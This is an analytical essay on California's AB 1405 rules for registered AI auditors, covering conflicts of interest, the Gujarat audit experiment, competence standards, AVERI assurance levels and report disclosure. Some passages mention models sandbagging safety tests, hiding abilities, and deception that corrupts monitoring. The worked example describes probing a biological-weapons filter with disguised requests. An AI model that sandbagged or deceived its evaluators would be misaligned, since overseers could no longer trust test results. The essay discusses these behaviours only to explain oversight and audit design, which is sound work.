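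On balance, the enacted rules are better at handling most conflicts during an audit. The ban on self-review is the biggest improvement, because consulting firms often want to sell a company both its controls and the audit of those controls. The rules are weaker on what happens after the report.

### Six difficult cases

A firm that wrote a developer's safety framework may not audit the developer against it. The ban expressly covers processes and controls that the auditor designed. Even if the firm judged only whether staff followed the framework, it might have to report a failure it had helped to cause, such as staff ignoring a rule because it was unworkable. A firm that only corrected two paragraphs of a draft has a good argument that its contribution was not material. Sister companies are a more worrying gap. If one subsidiary of a consulting group writes the framework and another audits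 it, the second is not literally reviewing its own work, and GovOps would have to rely on the rule against business relationships.

AB 1405 does not expressly ban a fee that depends on a clean result, although SB 813 has such a ban for independent verification organizations. A lawyer for the auditor would argue that the omission was deliberate. That argument should fail, because a bonus for a favourable report pays the auditor for its conclusion rather than for performing an audit, and that interest is very likely to impair its objectivity. A bonus for every fault found would distort the audit in the other direction. A high fee for repeating a failed audit might do the same, because the auditor would earn more by failing the client.

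A developer may pay an auditor partly in credits, which are prepaid use of the developer's models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has described accepting free access and credits from developers but no payment. Credits that an auditor uses to test the developer's own safeguards are a testing resource. If an auditor receives $150,000 in cash and $100,000 in credits to use in its other business, the credits are compensation, which AB 1405 does not limit to money. They are probably acceptable if their value is fixed and the developer cannot cancel them. If the developer can cancel them, the auditor has a reason to avoid displeasing it until the credits run out. An auditor that builds its own products on the developer's model has a similar problem even if it pays full price, because losing access could shut down its business.

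The 2025 text probably allowed a nonprofit to audit a developer in which one of its donors owned shares, since the financial interest belongs to the donor and not to the nonprofit. The enacted rule is stricter because it covers any relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity, even one with someone other than the auditee. A donor who gives 60 per cent of the nonprofit's budget and has most of a personal fortune in the developer should matter under this rule, while one who gives 5 per cent and holds the shares through an index fund should not. But clients and the public may never learn of the donor, because AB 1405 does not require auditors to disclose who funds them. Illinois does better, because its bill, as the Assembly privacy committee described it in July 2026, requires the audit report to set out the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts and any conflicts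 among the people who worked on it.

Suppose a firm earns $4 million of its $5 million in revenue from auditing one developer. The firm can argue that every dollar is reasonable pay for an audit. GovOps can reply that such pay is exempt only "by itself", and that the firm might not survive losing the client. GovOps's argument seems better, but applying it strictly would make it very hard to start a specialist firm, because a new firm's first client provides all of its income. The international ethics code for accountants calls for safeguards when one listed client provides 15 per cent of a firm's fees, and eventually requires the firm to give up the client if the dependence continues. GovOps could adopt a looser limit that tightens over a firm's first few years.

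A lead auditor can now legally join the developer a week after signing the audit, provided the job talks began after the audit ended. GovOps might suspect an earlier understanding, but it would need evidence, and neither the developer nor the departed employee is registered with it. An auditor who silently hoped for a job during the audit broke no rule on employment. However, if the former lead auditor now runs the controls that the audit firm has to examine, their old working relationship may disqualify the firm from the next audit.

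### The rules for auditors of listed companies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing the company and another $27 million from other services. A firm in that position risks losing much more than the audit fee if it upsets the client.

Sarbanes-Oxley bars a listed company's auditor from selling it certain services, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuations, internal auditing and management functions. The company's audit committee, made up of directors independent of management, must approve most other services in advance. AB 1405 has no list of banned services. Its self-review rule stops an auditor from examining a monitoring system it built. But if the auditor sells the developer $5 million of unrelated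 marketing advice, only the general rule on interests applies, and the auditor can argue about whether that much money would affect its judgement. A list of banned services would settle such arguments in advance. For AI, it might include writing safety frameworks, running safety tests and operating safeguards.

The federal act also requires the lead audit partner and the partner who reviews the audit to step aside after five years, so that someone new examines the company. AB 1405 has no such limit, so one person could lead a developer's audits indefinitely from 2029. Rotation would be difficult in a new field, since a small laboratory may have only one expert on biological risks. Federal rules exempt some very small accounting firms from rotation if the public audit regulator reviews their work regularly, and California could make a similar exception.

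The federal cooling-off rule also avoids the difficulty with section 16600. A firm may not audit a listed company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or another top accounting officer worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the new audit began. The individual can still take the job, but the company has to find another audit firm. GovOps could probably adopt a version of this rule under its power to add independence standards, for example by disqualifying a firm from auditing a developer for a year if the firm's lead auditor becomes the developer's head of safety. However, a developer could then get rid of a strict firm by hiring its best auditor.

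Federal rules bar a former employee of the client from taking part in an audit of any period in which he or she worked there. AB 1405 instead bars people who worked for the developer in the previous 12 months. An engineer who leaves a developer in December 2028 could therefore join a January 2030 audit of the developer's conduct in 2028 and 2029, which includes her own last year there. The federal approach is better on this point because it would keep her off that audit.

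### The auditee still chooses and pays

All of these rules remove ties that an auditor might have to a developer besides the audit itself. The developer still chooses and pays its auditor. It can informally ask five firms how they would treat a doubtful control and hire the most lenient one. That firm may still own no shares in the developer, have designed none of its controls and employ nobody who wants a job there.

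An auditor that writes a harsh report can lose much more than one year's fee. If it charges $200,000 a year and expects to keep the client for ten years, it risks losing up to $2 million. Auditors also have a reason to be strict, because a reputation for leniency makes their reports less valuable. But this reason holds only if readers can tell a lenient audit from a good one, and most cannot inspect the developer's records.

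Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a company's audit committee, rather than its managers, must hire the auditor, set its pay and oversee its work. The act also created a board to inspect auditors, funded mainly by fees on listed companies. AB 1405 doesn't stop managers from choosing the auditor, and it doesn't create an inspection board. A developer's head of safety could hire the firm that will judge the safety department, and GovOps can investigate an auditor only after someone files a report.

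In the letter that the Assembly committee quoted, the trade groups that opposed AB 1405 wrote that independence and professional standards mattered "perhaps even more" than whether an auditor was a third party. They were right, and their point is also a good argument against letting companies choose their own auditors, although the groups did not draw that conclusion.

### The Gujarat experiment

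The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in India. In the 1990s, the state of Gujarat began requiring yearly environmental audits of many polluting plants. Plants chose and paid private auditors, who measured air and water pollution and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

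The researchers took 473 plants and randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system. The others kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system differed in several ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was higher than the usual market price.
- Independent technical teams returned to some of the plants soon after the audit and repeated a random sample of the measurements.
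- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

The researchers also had measurements repeated at plants under the old system to compare what auditors reported with what the plants were emitting. For particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit, when 59 per cent actually did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers that would pass.

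Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives changed their behaviour and that the new system did not simply attract more honest people.

The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings between plants, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. They probably did so because they could no longer buy a passing report and expected the regulator to act on an honest one. Gujarat adopted random assignment in its regular audit programme in 2015.

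The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment, higher fees, repeated measurements and a bonus for accuracy together, so its results cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. Central payment alone might have achieved much less.

### What carries over to AI

An auditor in Gujarat who reported too much smoke could lose the client, and so could an AI auditor who reports that a developer skipped its safety tests. Gujarat's auditors already needed state approval, which was not enough to keep them honest, so a registry alone may not be enough for AI auditors either.

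A bigger difference is that pollution measurements are easier to check than AI audits. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the two readings. Much of an AI audit depends on judgement, such as whether a safety committee had real authority, and two honest auditors could disagree. But many of the underlying facts can be rechecked, such as whether the test records for a release exist and what dates they carry. AB 1405 helps a little by requiring auditors to keep the evidence for their results for ten years, so a second auditor could rework a sample of old audits.

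Random assignment would also be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and a pool of auditors who could all do roughly the same measurements. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and a firm that is good at checking chatbots for children may know nothing about biological weapons. Developers would object to opening their most valuable secrets to a firm they had not vetted. A regulator could draw at random from a short list of firms with the right skills and security, although this would achieve little if the list had only two names.

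The most important difference is that Gujarat's plants had to be audited, while SB 53 does not require Californian developers to have an audit. If the state assigned a developer a strict auditor, the developer could cancel the audit. Random assignment therefore needs a law that requires the audit. The regulator in Gujarat also received the results, whereas AB 1405 requires the auditor to report only to the company being audited, which weakens any pressure on that company to improve.

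### Proposals for pooled funding

According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic's June 2026 framework recommended government funding or "pooled funding" so that evaluators could remain "financially independent of any given developer". It also recommended funding for new organisations that want to become evaluators. Anthropic is itself a developer, so its proposal would make its own evaluators less dependent on it.

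In a simple version, five developers might each pay $1 million a year into a fund that would pay for all five evaluations. An evaluator that criticised one developer would receive the same fee as one that praised it. If payments were voluntary, an angry developer could withdraw a fifth of the money, but a compulsory levy based on revenue would prevent that. If the five developers controlled the fund together, they would all prefer gentle evaluators, and the evaluators would depend on one large client instead of five separate ones.

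Anthropic's proposal also left part of the problem in place, because developers would still choose their evaluators. An evaluator that wants more work will try to please whoever selects it, even if someone else pays. Gujarat changed both who selected auditors and who paid them. The draft Great American AI Act would have a federal center write conflict-of-interest rules for licensed evaluators, but developers would still hire the evaluators.

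GovOps could not build such a system on its own. It can add standards for auditors, including a limit on income from one client, a rotation requirement and an express ban on fees that depend on the audit's result. But AB 1405 gives it no authority over whom companies hire, and the registration fund may pay only for administering the law. The legislature would have to act, and the child safety audits under SB 1119 would be the natural place to start, because operators cannot refuse them. The state could draw three suitable registered auditors at random, let the operator reject two, pay the third from a levy on operators, and have a second team repeat one audit in ten. Some of the results would be fairly easy to check, because the second team could send the chatbot 200 messages from a simulated teenager in crisis and count how often it followed the operator's protocol.

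## Competence and the standards an audit must follow

An auditor with no ties to a developer can still do poor work, so AB 1405 also sets requirements for competence and standards. The enacted text on CalMatters requires the people assigned to a covered AI audit to have, together, the "knowledge, skills, and abilities necessary to competently perform the audit", including any specialised expertise it needs. The audit must also follow "widely recognized industry standards appropriate to the system or model being audited", but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and few are available for frontier models.

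### A competent team

Because the duty applies to the team as a whole, no single member has to know everything. An audit of a developer's promises about biological weapons might need an accountant who can sample records, an engineer who can read system logs and a biologist. A non-specialist can confirm that a test took place before a release, but it takes a biologist to notice that the test contained only textbook questions. The firm must assign these people to the audit, and naming a well-known biologist as an adviser without showing her the records would not be enough.

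In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent account of what an audit team needs. They regard deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance as the minimum, with specialists added for subjects such as biological weapons. They expect firms to subcontract, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit, because few organisations have all of this expertise.

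AB 1405 does not specify how to measure competence. In its April 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed to certificates from bodies such as the Institute of Internal Auditors. Such a certificate is good evidence that someone can plan an audit, but weak evidence that they can test a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues propose a new accreditation with a basic tier and separate endorsements in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.

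Clients may also find it hard to check who did the work, because the audit report does not have to name the team. The Illinois act requires a list of the people involved.

### Where no standard exists

Bauer-Kahan's first version of the bill required auditors to follow "generally accepted industry best practices". In July 2025 the Senate Governmental Organization Committee set out an amendment that changed this to "widely recognized industry standards". The new wording is easier to satisfy in that a standard can be widely recognized without everyone agreeing that it is right. But it is also more demanding, because "standards" suggests published documents, whereas "practices" can be habits.

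The exception for missing standards came later. Without it, an auditor of a frontier model might have had to refuse the job or break the law. The Illinois wording that the Assembly privacy committee quoted in July 2026 requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and has no such exception.

The words "to the extent" make California's exception partial. For example, no recognised method exists for finding out whether a model is hiding its abilities, so an auditor has to improvise the test, but must still follow the established rules for sampling records and keeping evidence. The duties of competence and impartial judgement also apply to the improvised part. AB 1405 does not expressly require the report to disclose that no standard covered a step, although an honest description of the audit's limitations would probably include this.

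The clause calls for standards suited to the "system or model", a phrase left over from the 2025 bill, but a covered AI audit examines only the controls. Taken literally, the phrase could exclude any standard on how a company manages its AI work. A court would probably reject that reading, because the same section names ISO among the bodies whose standards an auditor might apply. The clause also doesn't stop an auditor from choosing the easier of two recognised standards that fit the same audit.

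### What GovOps can add

GovOps can add professional standards on independence, objectivity, integrity, competence and professional conduct. Besides training, the agency could require a specialist on certain audits or a review of each report by someone outside the team. These additions might not bind licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules, but they must still follow industry standards.

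Technical methods are not on that list. A rule that an auditor must test at least 60 records, or must attack a safety filter in a particular way, would be easier to challenge in court than a training requirement. GovOps could more easily defend a regulation, made under its general rulemaking power, that states which published standards it considers "widely recognized" and for which kinds of audit. It would have to update that regulation as the standards change, because a regulation usually adopts a dated edition of a standard.

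The state commission once planned under SB 813 would have made this easier, because each of its standards would have identified the law and the type of AI system it applied to. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) welcomed the commission's removal. The enacted text on GovBuddy keeps the working groups, whose findings could still help GovOps choose standards for AB 1405, but neither law requires GovOps to use them that way.

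### ISO and NIST standards

Auditors are most likely to cite the standard ISO/IEC 42001, which describes a management system for AI. A company that follows it sets a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI and the effects on people, checks its own performance and corrects faults. An auditor can use it to show that a developer manages AI risk in an organised way. The standard does not set a maximum error rate or a level of danger at which a developer must stop a release, so two certified companies could choose very different limits.

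A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, and builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, according to ISO (2025). Following it helps a certifier demonstrate "competence, consistency and reliability", according to IEC (2025), the electrical standards body that publishes it with ISO. *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), from BSI, Britain's national standards body, links the need for specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff to how new the market is.

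ISO/IEC 42006 is the closest published match to AB 1405's competence duty, but it was written for certification audits, not for checking a developer's SB 53 framework. An auditor doing that check could use the standard's criteria to choose staff, though meeting them would not prove that the team understood biological weapons. ISO sells the document for 159 Swiss francs, so even a small firm would struggle to argue that it was not "available".

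The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is free and voluntary. It groups a company's work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. BSA recommends that companies use it to set up risk management programmes. An auditor could use it to spot gaps, such as when a developer measures a risk but has nobody responsible for acting on the result. However, it has no pass mark and no rule for how much evidence an auditor should collect.

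Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published in October 2026, calls the NIST document the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk. BSA notes that one international committee has published more than 20 standards related to AI. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a standard can concern AI without giving an auditor anything to test a developer against.

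### On paper, in practice and in effect

These standards are more useful for some conclusions than for others. For example, if a developer has a rule that a safety officer must approve each release, an auditor can read the rule and confirm that it names an officer and gives that person the power to refuse approval. ISO/IEC 42001 is a good guide for this check.

To find out whether staff follow the rule, the auditor has to look at what happened. If the developer made 12 releases in a year but the records contain only 11 approvals, the auditor has found a failure that reading the policy would not have revealed. Ordinary auditing methods work well for this question, which the audit report has to cover.

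The models could still be dangerous even if all 12 approvals were in order. The officer may have relied on tests that were too easy, or a model may have deliberately underperformed on them, which researchers call sandbagging. To judge whether the rule makes the models safe, an auditor has to assess the tests themselves, and there is no widely recognised standard for doing so. A covered AI audit need not include that assessment, and a clean result is not evidence that the auditor made one.

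### AVERI's assurance levels

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has proposed four AI Assurance Levels to label how much an audit can establish. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage wrote with researchers from many other organisations, sets out the levels. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit to argue for external audits of frontier models, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

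| Level | Time and rough cost | Typical access | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment |
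| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions; staff interviews | Careless practice; selective use of favourable test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, relevant staff and safety records | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring equipment |
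| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 only AAL-1 was in use. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become feasible during 2027 if heavy investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

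By these definitions, an auditor working at AAL-1 cannot reliably describe whether a developer adhered to its protocols, which is an important part of AB 1405's report, because the auditor cannot detect gaps between paperwork and practice. Detecting them takes the records and interviews that come with AAL-2. The audit might still cost less than $1 million, because a covered AI audit can leave out attacking the model and investigating sandbagging, which make up much of the work at AAL-2.

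AB 1405 does not require auditors to use these levels or anything like them. They are a proposal by a group of researchers and would be hard to describe as a widely recognised industry standard. The same is true of AEF-1, a recent standard for outside evaluations of frontier models that requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on the result.

### Access depends on the contract

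AB 1405 gives auditors no right of access to a developer's models, records or staff. The developer decides in the contract what the auditor can access. If it withholds something important, the auditor must describe what is missing in the report, but the developer doesn't have to provide it.

Illinois entitles auditors to all the material reasonably necessary for their work. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would give an independent evaluator the unredacted risk report, the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to relevant questions. Staff of Bauer-Kahan's committee had already written in April 2025 that accurate reports depend on auditors having access to information.

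Developers have good reason to be cautious, because a leak could expose an unreleased model or details of its security. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work at the developer's offices or on monitored computers, and that only part of the team see the most sensitive material. If a developer refuses access without good reason, they want auditors to treat the refusal as evidence against the developer. Financial auditors usually respond more mildly, by qualifying their opinion or declining to give one.

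Giving auditors a right of access would achieve little while the developer can cancel the audit. GovOps might achieve more by forbidding registered auditors from concluding that a developer followed a protocol unless they had chosen their own sample and seen the original records. The developer could still refuse access, but it would not get the favourable conclusion. Such a rule arguably concerns competence and professional conduct, so GovOps could adopt it without any power over developers.

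### Whether standards must come first

The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the state should not register AI auditors until there were objective standards for judging them. Laura Bennett, speaking for the Chamber at a Senate hearing on 8 July 2025, warned that a registry without clear standards "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality and will ...", according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-written summary of the hearing.

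Letters from the Chamber and its allies, which the legislature's committees quoted, give the reasoning in more detail:

- AI auditing lacks the standards, professional framework and resources it needs, as BSA also argued.
- Audits will therefore differ in quality, and companies, shareholders, the public and courts will have no clear standard for judging which reports to rely on.
- Companies will pay a great deal for a "false sense of security".
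- Poor audits will make people distrust both the results and the technology, while the cost holds back innovation and competition.
- Besides certificates, auditors should first have a duty of confidentiality and face legal and reputational consequences for misconduct.

The coalition preferred to encourage voluntary outside assessments and self-assessments until the field matured.

The claim about missing standards is largely correct for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues want many more audits, yet they agree that no set of criteria is both accepted and detailed enough. The claim is much weaker for routine work, such as checking whether an officer approved each release. Some of the coalition's other complaints are out of date, because the final law added a duty of competence and a power to investigate auditors.

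One reply is that standards develop through practice. The Assembly committee's April 2025 analysis argued that the bill left room for auditors and industry to develop them, and that auditors could meanwhile borrow methods from other fields. One is Claims-Arguments-Evidence, a method used in safety-critical work in which a company states a claim, argues for it and lists the supporting evidence. TechEquity Action wrote in a letter quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee that a new field "needs structure and standards to grow".

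The committee pointed to New York City, where a 2021 law requiring audits of automated hiring tools produced specialist firms such as Holistic AI and Babl. This is good evidence that demand creates auditors, but it does not show that their methods improve. Methods improve when auditors learn which audits were wrong and why. Because an auditor only has to report to the company it audited, other auditors may never learn from its mistakes.

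Still, the Chamber's alternative also depends on practice, because voluntary assessments can mature the field only if assessors learn from them. AB 1405 leaves audits voluntary too, so the two sides differ mainly over whether people selling audits should have to register in the meantime. The Chamber would leave standards to established bodies, which it says bring together thousands of experts "over many years", but frontier models change within months.

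Brundage and colleagues recommend measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, which would test the Chamber's prediction. If five registered auditors examined the same records and only three found a breach, the Chamber's worry about inconsistency would look justified. AB 1405 does not require such a test.

The other reply is that auditors must disclose their methods, so clients can judge them without an agreed standard. It draws on a 2024 report in which the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised auditors working without consensus standards to "show their work".

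The 2025 bill required auditors to file procedures detailed enough for a third party to assess, which was a good answer to criticism of the bill. The final law dropped that requirement, so the filed procedures can be much less detailed. A client comparing two auditors might learn only that both use ISO/IEC 42001.

The Chamber was right that registering auditors does not make their work consistent. That is a strong reason for GovOps to settle some standards before 2029, but a much weaker reason to leave auditors unregulated, because companies are already hiring them.

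### Testing one promise

Suppose a developer promises in its SB 53 framework that staff will review within 24 hours every conversation its biological-weapons filter flags. An auditor could test the promise over three months as follows.

| Question | What the auditor does | What governs the step |
|---|---|---|
| What did the developer promise? | Settles what counts as a flag and a review, and when the 24 hours begin | SB 53 and the framework's own words |
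| Who should do the work? | Assigns a log engineer, a sampling expert and a biologist | AB 1405's competence duty, with ISO/IEC 42006 as a guide |
| Does a procedure exist? | Reads the instructions and staff rota, and follows one flag from the filter to a decision | ISO/IEC 42001, with the NIST framework as a guide |
| Did every flag reach the reviewers? | Compares the filter's own log with the review queue | General auditing standards on evidence |
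| Were the reviews on time? | Checks a random sample of 60 | General auditing standards on sampling |
| Were the decisions sound? | Has the biologist repeat the 60 reviews without seeing the first answers | No widely recognised standard |
| Does the filter catch dangerous requests? | Sends it disguised requests | No widely recognised standard |

If the filter's log contains 9,140 flags but the review queue contains only 9,020, staff never saw the other 120 conversations, and the developer has broken its promise. The auditor could easily miss this if the developer refused access to the log and instead supplied a list drawn from the queue.

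Three of the 60 sampled reviews were late. That is 5 per cent, but with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 per cent, or roughly 90 to 1,250 late reviews. Even if none of the sampled reviews had been late, the true rate could still have been nearly 5 per cent. The promise covers every flag, so one late review is technically a breach. None of the ISO or NIST documents sets a rate at which lateness becomes serious, and the auditor has to explain its own judgement.

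The biologist then disagrees with nine of the 60 decisions, all of which staff had closed as harmless. A second biologist could help show whether the staff were careless or the cases were hard. The developer may object that it promised prompt reviews, not correct ones. The auditor could answer that clicking "harmless" without reading the conversation is not a review, but an honest mistake by a trained reviewer probably does not break the promise.

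Finally, the auditor sends the filter 200 disguised requests for help with a biological weapon, and it flags 130. The other 70 would never have reached a reviewer, however quickly the staff worked. But if the agreed scope covers only the reviews, the auditor does not have to run this test or say in the report that no one ran it.

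## The audit report and who may read it

AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to report its findings in writing, but only the audited company has a right to receive the report. The law's detailed rules on what a report must contain are therefore of little use to anyone outside the company.

### The six required items

Under the enacted text on CalMatters, the report must include at least:

- the scope and objectives of the audit
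- the results, with any documentation needed to show their basis
- for each deficiency, measures that would reasonably address it, "if appropriate"
- whether the auditee has implemented and adhered to its internal safety standards and protocols, as far as they fall within the scope
- the limitations of the audit
- a signed and dated statement that the auditor followed AB 1405's requirements

The scope keeps readers from mistaking a clean report on one control for a clean report on the whole company. The documentation lets someone else check the results. The remedies are for the managers who have to fix the faults. The fourth item covers whether the company put its safety rules in place and whether staff follow them.

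The 2025 bill did not require the auditor to describe adherence or limitations, and its signed statement certified only that the audit had been completed. The enacted statement certifies more, so an auditor who signs it while owning a large stake in the developer makes a false statement.

AB 1405 does not specify how an auditor must state its conclusion. An auditor could list four deficiencies without making clear whether together they violate SB 53, and a reader without legal training might not be able to tell.

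### The statement of limits

The auditor must describe any matters within the scope that it did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems or access available to it. This is probably the most important item for an outside reader, because the same result can rest on very different evidence. A finding of no missed tests is much more reassuring if the auditor searched the developer's launch system than if it read a list prepared by the developer's safety team.

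The statement also puts some pressure on a developer to cooperate, since it records any refusal of access. But the developer already knows what it withheld, so the pressure works only if someone else reads the report, such as a director who had assumed the auditors saw everything, or a hospital that asks for the report before buying the product.

### Who receives the report and who keeps the records

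The auditor does not have to file the report with GovOps, and neither the auditor nor the developer has to publish it. The registry lists auditors but not their clients, so the public cannot learn from it that an audit took place. AB 1405 also sets no deadline for delivering the report.

For at least ten years, the auditor must keep everything it gave the auditee and any documentation needed to show the basis of the results. A contract requiring the auditor to destroy these records after six months could not override that duty. If a model released in 2029 injured someone in 2034, the auditor's file might be the only surviving record of what the developer knew. The injured person could seek it by subpoena, and GovOps could ask for it while investigating the auditor.

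The duty to keep records covers documents that support the audit's results, but may not cover those that contradict them. Suppose an engineer tells the auditor that her team often skips tests, and the auditor decides that she is mistaken. Notes of that interview may not be "necessary to demonstrate the basis" of a favourable result, though an investigator would especially want to see them. GovOps could close this gap by requiring auditors to keep all significant evidence, including evidence they rejected. The law also does not provide for the records of an auditor that goes out of business.

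### A specimen report

Marlow AI is a hypothetical large developer whose SB 53 framework promises a biological-weapons test before each release. In 2029 it released four models and ran the test on three of them. The table shows what an honest auditor might write under each heading, and what Marlow might choose to quote on its website.

| Required item | What the auditor writes | What Marlow quotes |
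|---|---|---|
| Scope and objectives | We examined whether Marlow ran its biological-weapons test before each of its four releases in 2029. We did not examine the quality of the test. | "We examined whether Marlow ran its biological-weapons test" |
| Results and their basis | Marlow ran the test before the February, May and November releases. It did not run the test before the August release. We attach the test records and launch logs. | "Marlow ran the test before the February, May and November releases." |
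| Remedies | Marlow should test the August model now and change its launch system to block any release without a test record. | Nothing |
| Adherence to protocols | Marlow has implemented its testing procedure but did not adhere to it in August. | "Marlow has implemented its testing procedure" |
| Limitations | Marlow gave us copies of the test records but no access to the testing system, so we could not confirm that the copies were accurate. It did not let us interview the manager who approved the August release, and we do not know why nobody ran the test. | Nothing |
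| Signed statement | We conducted this audit in accordance with the requirements of AB 1405. Signed and dated 4 March 2030. | The whole statement |

If Marlow publishes nothing, outsiders won't learn about the missed test through AB 1405. They might find a clue through SB 53, which requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. A careful reader might notice that the August summary has no biological result, or that its result comes from the May model.

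Publishing the favourable extract may be worse than publishing nothing. Every quoted word is true, but a reader who has forgotten the August release will conclude that Marlow kept its promise and that a state-registered auditor confirmed it. The extract is probably illegal, because SB 53 prohibits a large developer from making materially misleading statements about its compliance with its framework. However, the Attorney General would need a reason to suspect the extract before acting. The auditor would know at once that it was misleading, but AB 1405 does not require the auditor to correct it, and the auditor's contract with Marlow may forbid a correction.

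Large customers can protect themselves by refusing to buy until they have seen the full report, as many already do with suppliers' security audits. A teenager or a small business using Marlow's chatbot doesn't have that bargaining power.

### Two rules that the rewrite deleted

The 2025 bill prohibited an auditor from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in an audit report. It also had a detailed section on confidentiality, under which an auditor could disclose a client's confidential information only with the client's written authorization or in certain cases:

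- to comply with a subpoena or summons that a court could enforce
- to defend itself in a legal proceeding that the client had started
- to answer an official inquiry from a state or federal regulator
- to consult another enrolled auditor, or to let a professional body review its work
- to sell or merge its practice, under a nondisclosure agreement
- where state or federal law specifically permitted the disclosure

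The list closely resembled California's existing confidentiality rule for accountants. The August 2026 rewrite removed the section and the ban on misrepresentation. The legislature's analyses that month summarised the main amendments but mentioned neither deletion.

The enacted law omits the old ban on misrepresentation, but it requires auditors to use "impartial professional judgment" in reporting their findings. An auditor who knowingly reports a test that never happened violates that requirement. This duty may even cover more than the old ban did, because GovOps does not have to prove that the auditor knew a statement was false. Still, an express ban would be simpler to enforce. SB 813 has something close to one for IVOs. Its enacted text on CalMatters requires GovOps to consider material misrepresentations in audit reports when deciding whether to end an IVO's designation.

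The confidentiality rules are harder to replace. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a letter from trade groups that wanted auditors to have a duty to protect proprietary information "unless legally compelled to disclose". The 2025 bill contained roughly that duty, but the law that passed omits it.

### What general law and contracts cover

An auditor that lies in a report can still be sued for fraud, but claims over carelessness are more limited. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), a case about a computer company's audited accounts, the California Supreme Court held that generally only an auditor's client can sue it for negligence. Others can sue over a careless misstatement only if the auditor knew that they, or a narrow group they belonged to, would rely on the report. If courts treat AI auditors the same way, a confidential report will leave hardly anyone but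 the developer able to sue over careless work, and a developer that received an undeservedly clean report has little reason to do so.

Trade secret law protects some of what an auditor learns, and the contract between auditor and developer will cover most of the rest. Developers will almost certainly insist on a nondisclosure clause. Under the enacted law, that clause could require the auditor to notify the developer and wait for a subpoena before answering a letter from the Attorney General. The 2025 bill would have let the auditor answer without asking its client. AB 1405 protects the auditor's employees if they report the auditor's own violations, but that protection does not help an auditor who wants to warn the public about a client.

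GovOps can add standards of integrity and professional conduct, and it could use that power to restore much of what the rewrite removed. A standard expressly allowing auditors to answer official inquiries would be especially useful, because it would give them a reason to refuse a more restrictive contract.

### Europe's published audits

The European Union requires the largest online platforms and search engines to publish their audit reports. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), each must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess its compliance with the act. The company may redact sensitive information before publishing the report (Holznagel, 2025, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*). For example, Google (2025) released its Google Play audit report as a "Non-Confidential Version".

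The auditor gives a separate opinion on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. The last two should come with recommendations and, where applicable, a timetable, according to Google's report on carrying out its auditor's recommendations. Platforms also publish these follow-up reports, so readers can see which recommendations a company rejected.

The first round, in 2024, covered 19 services, and every audit except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. KPMG (2026), which audits some of the platforms itself, compared the first two rounds:

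| Opinion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG describes this as a steady improvement. Platforms may well have become more compliant, but the figures could also have improved because auditors became more lenient. The figures add up to 100 per cent, so they seem to exclude the duties on which auditors declined to give an opinion.

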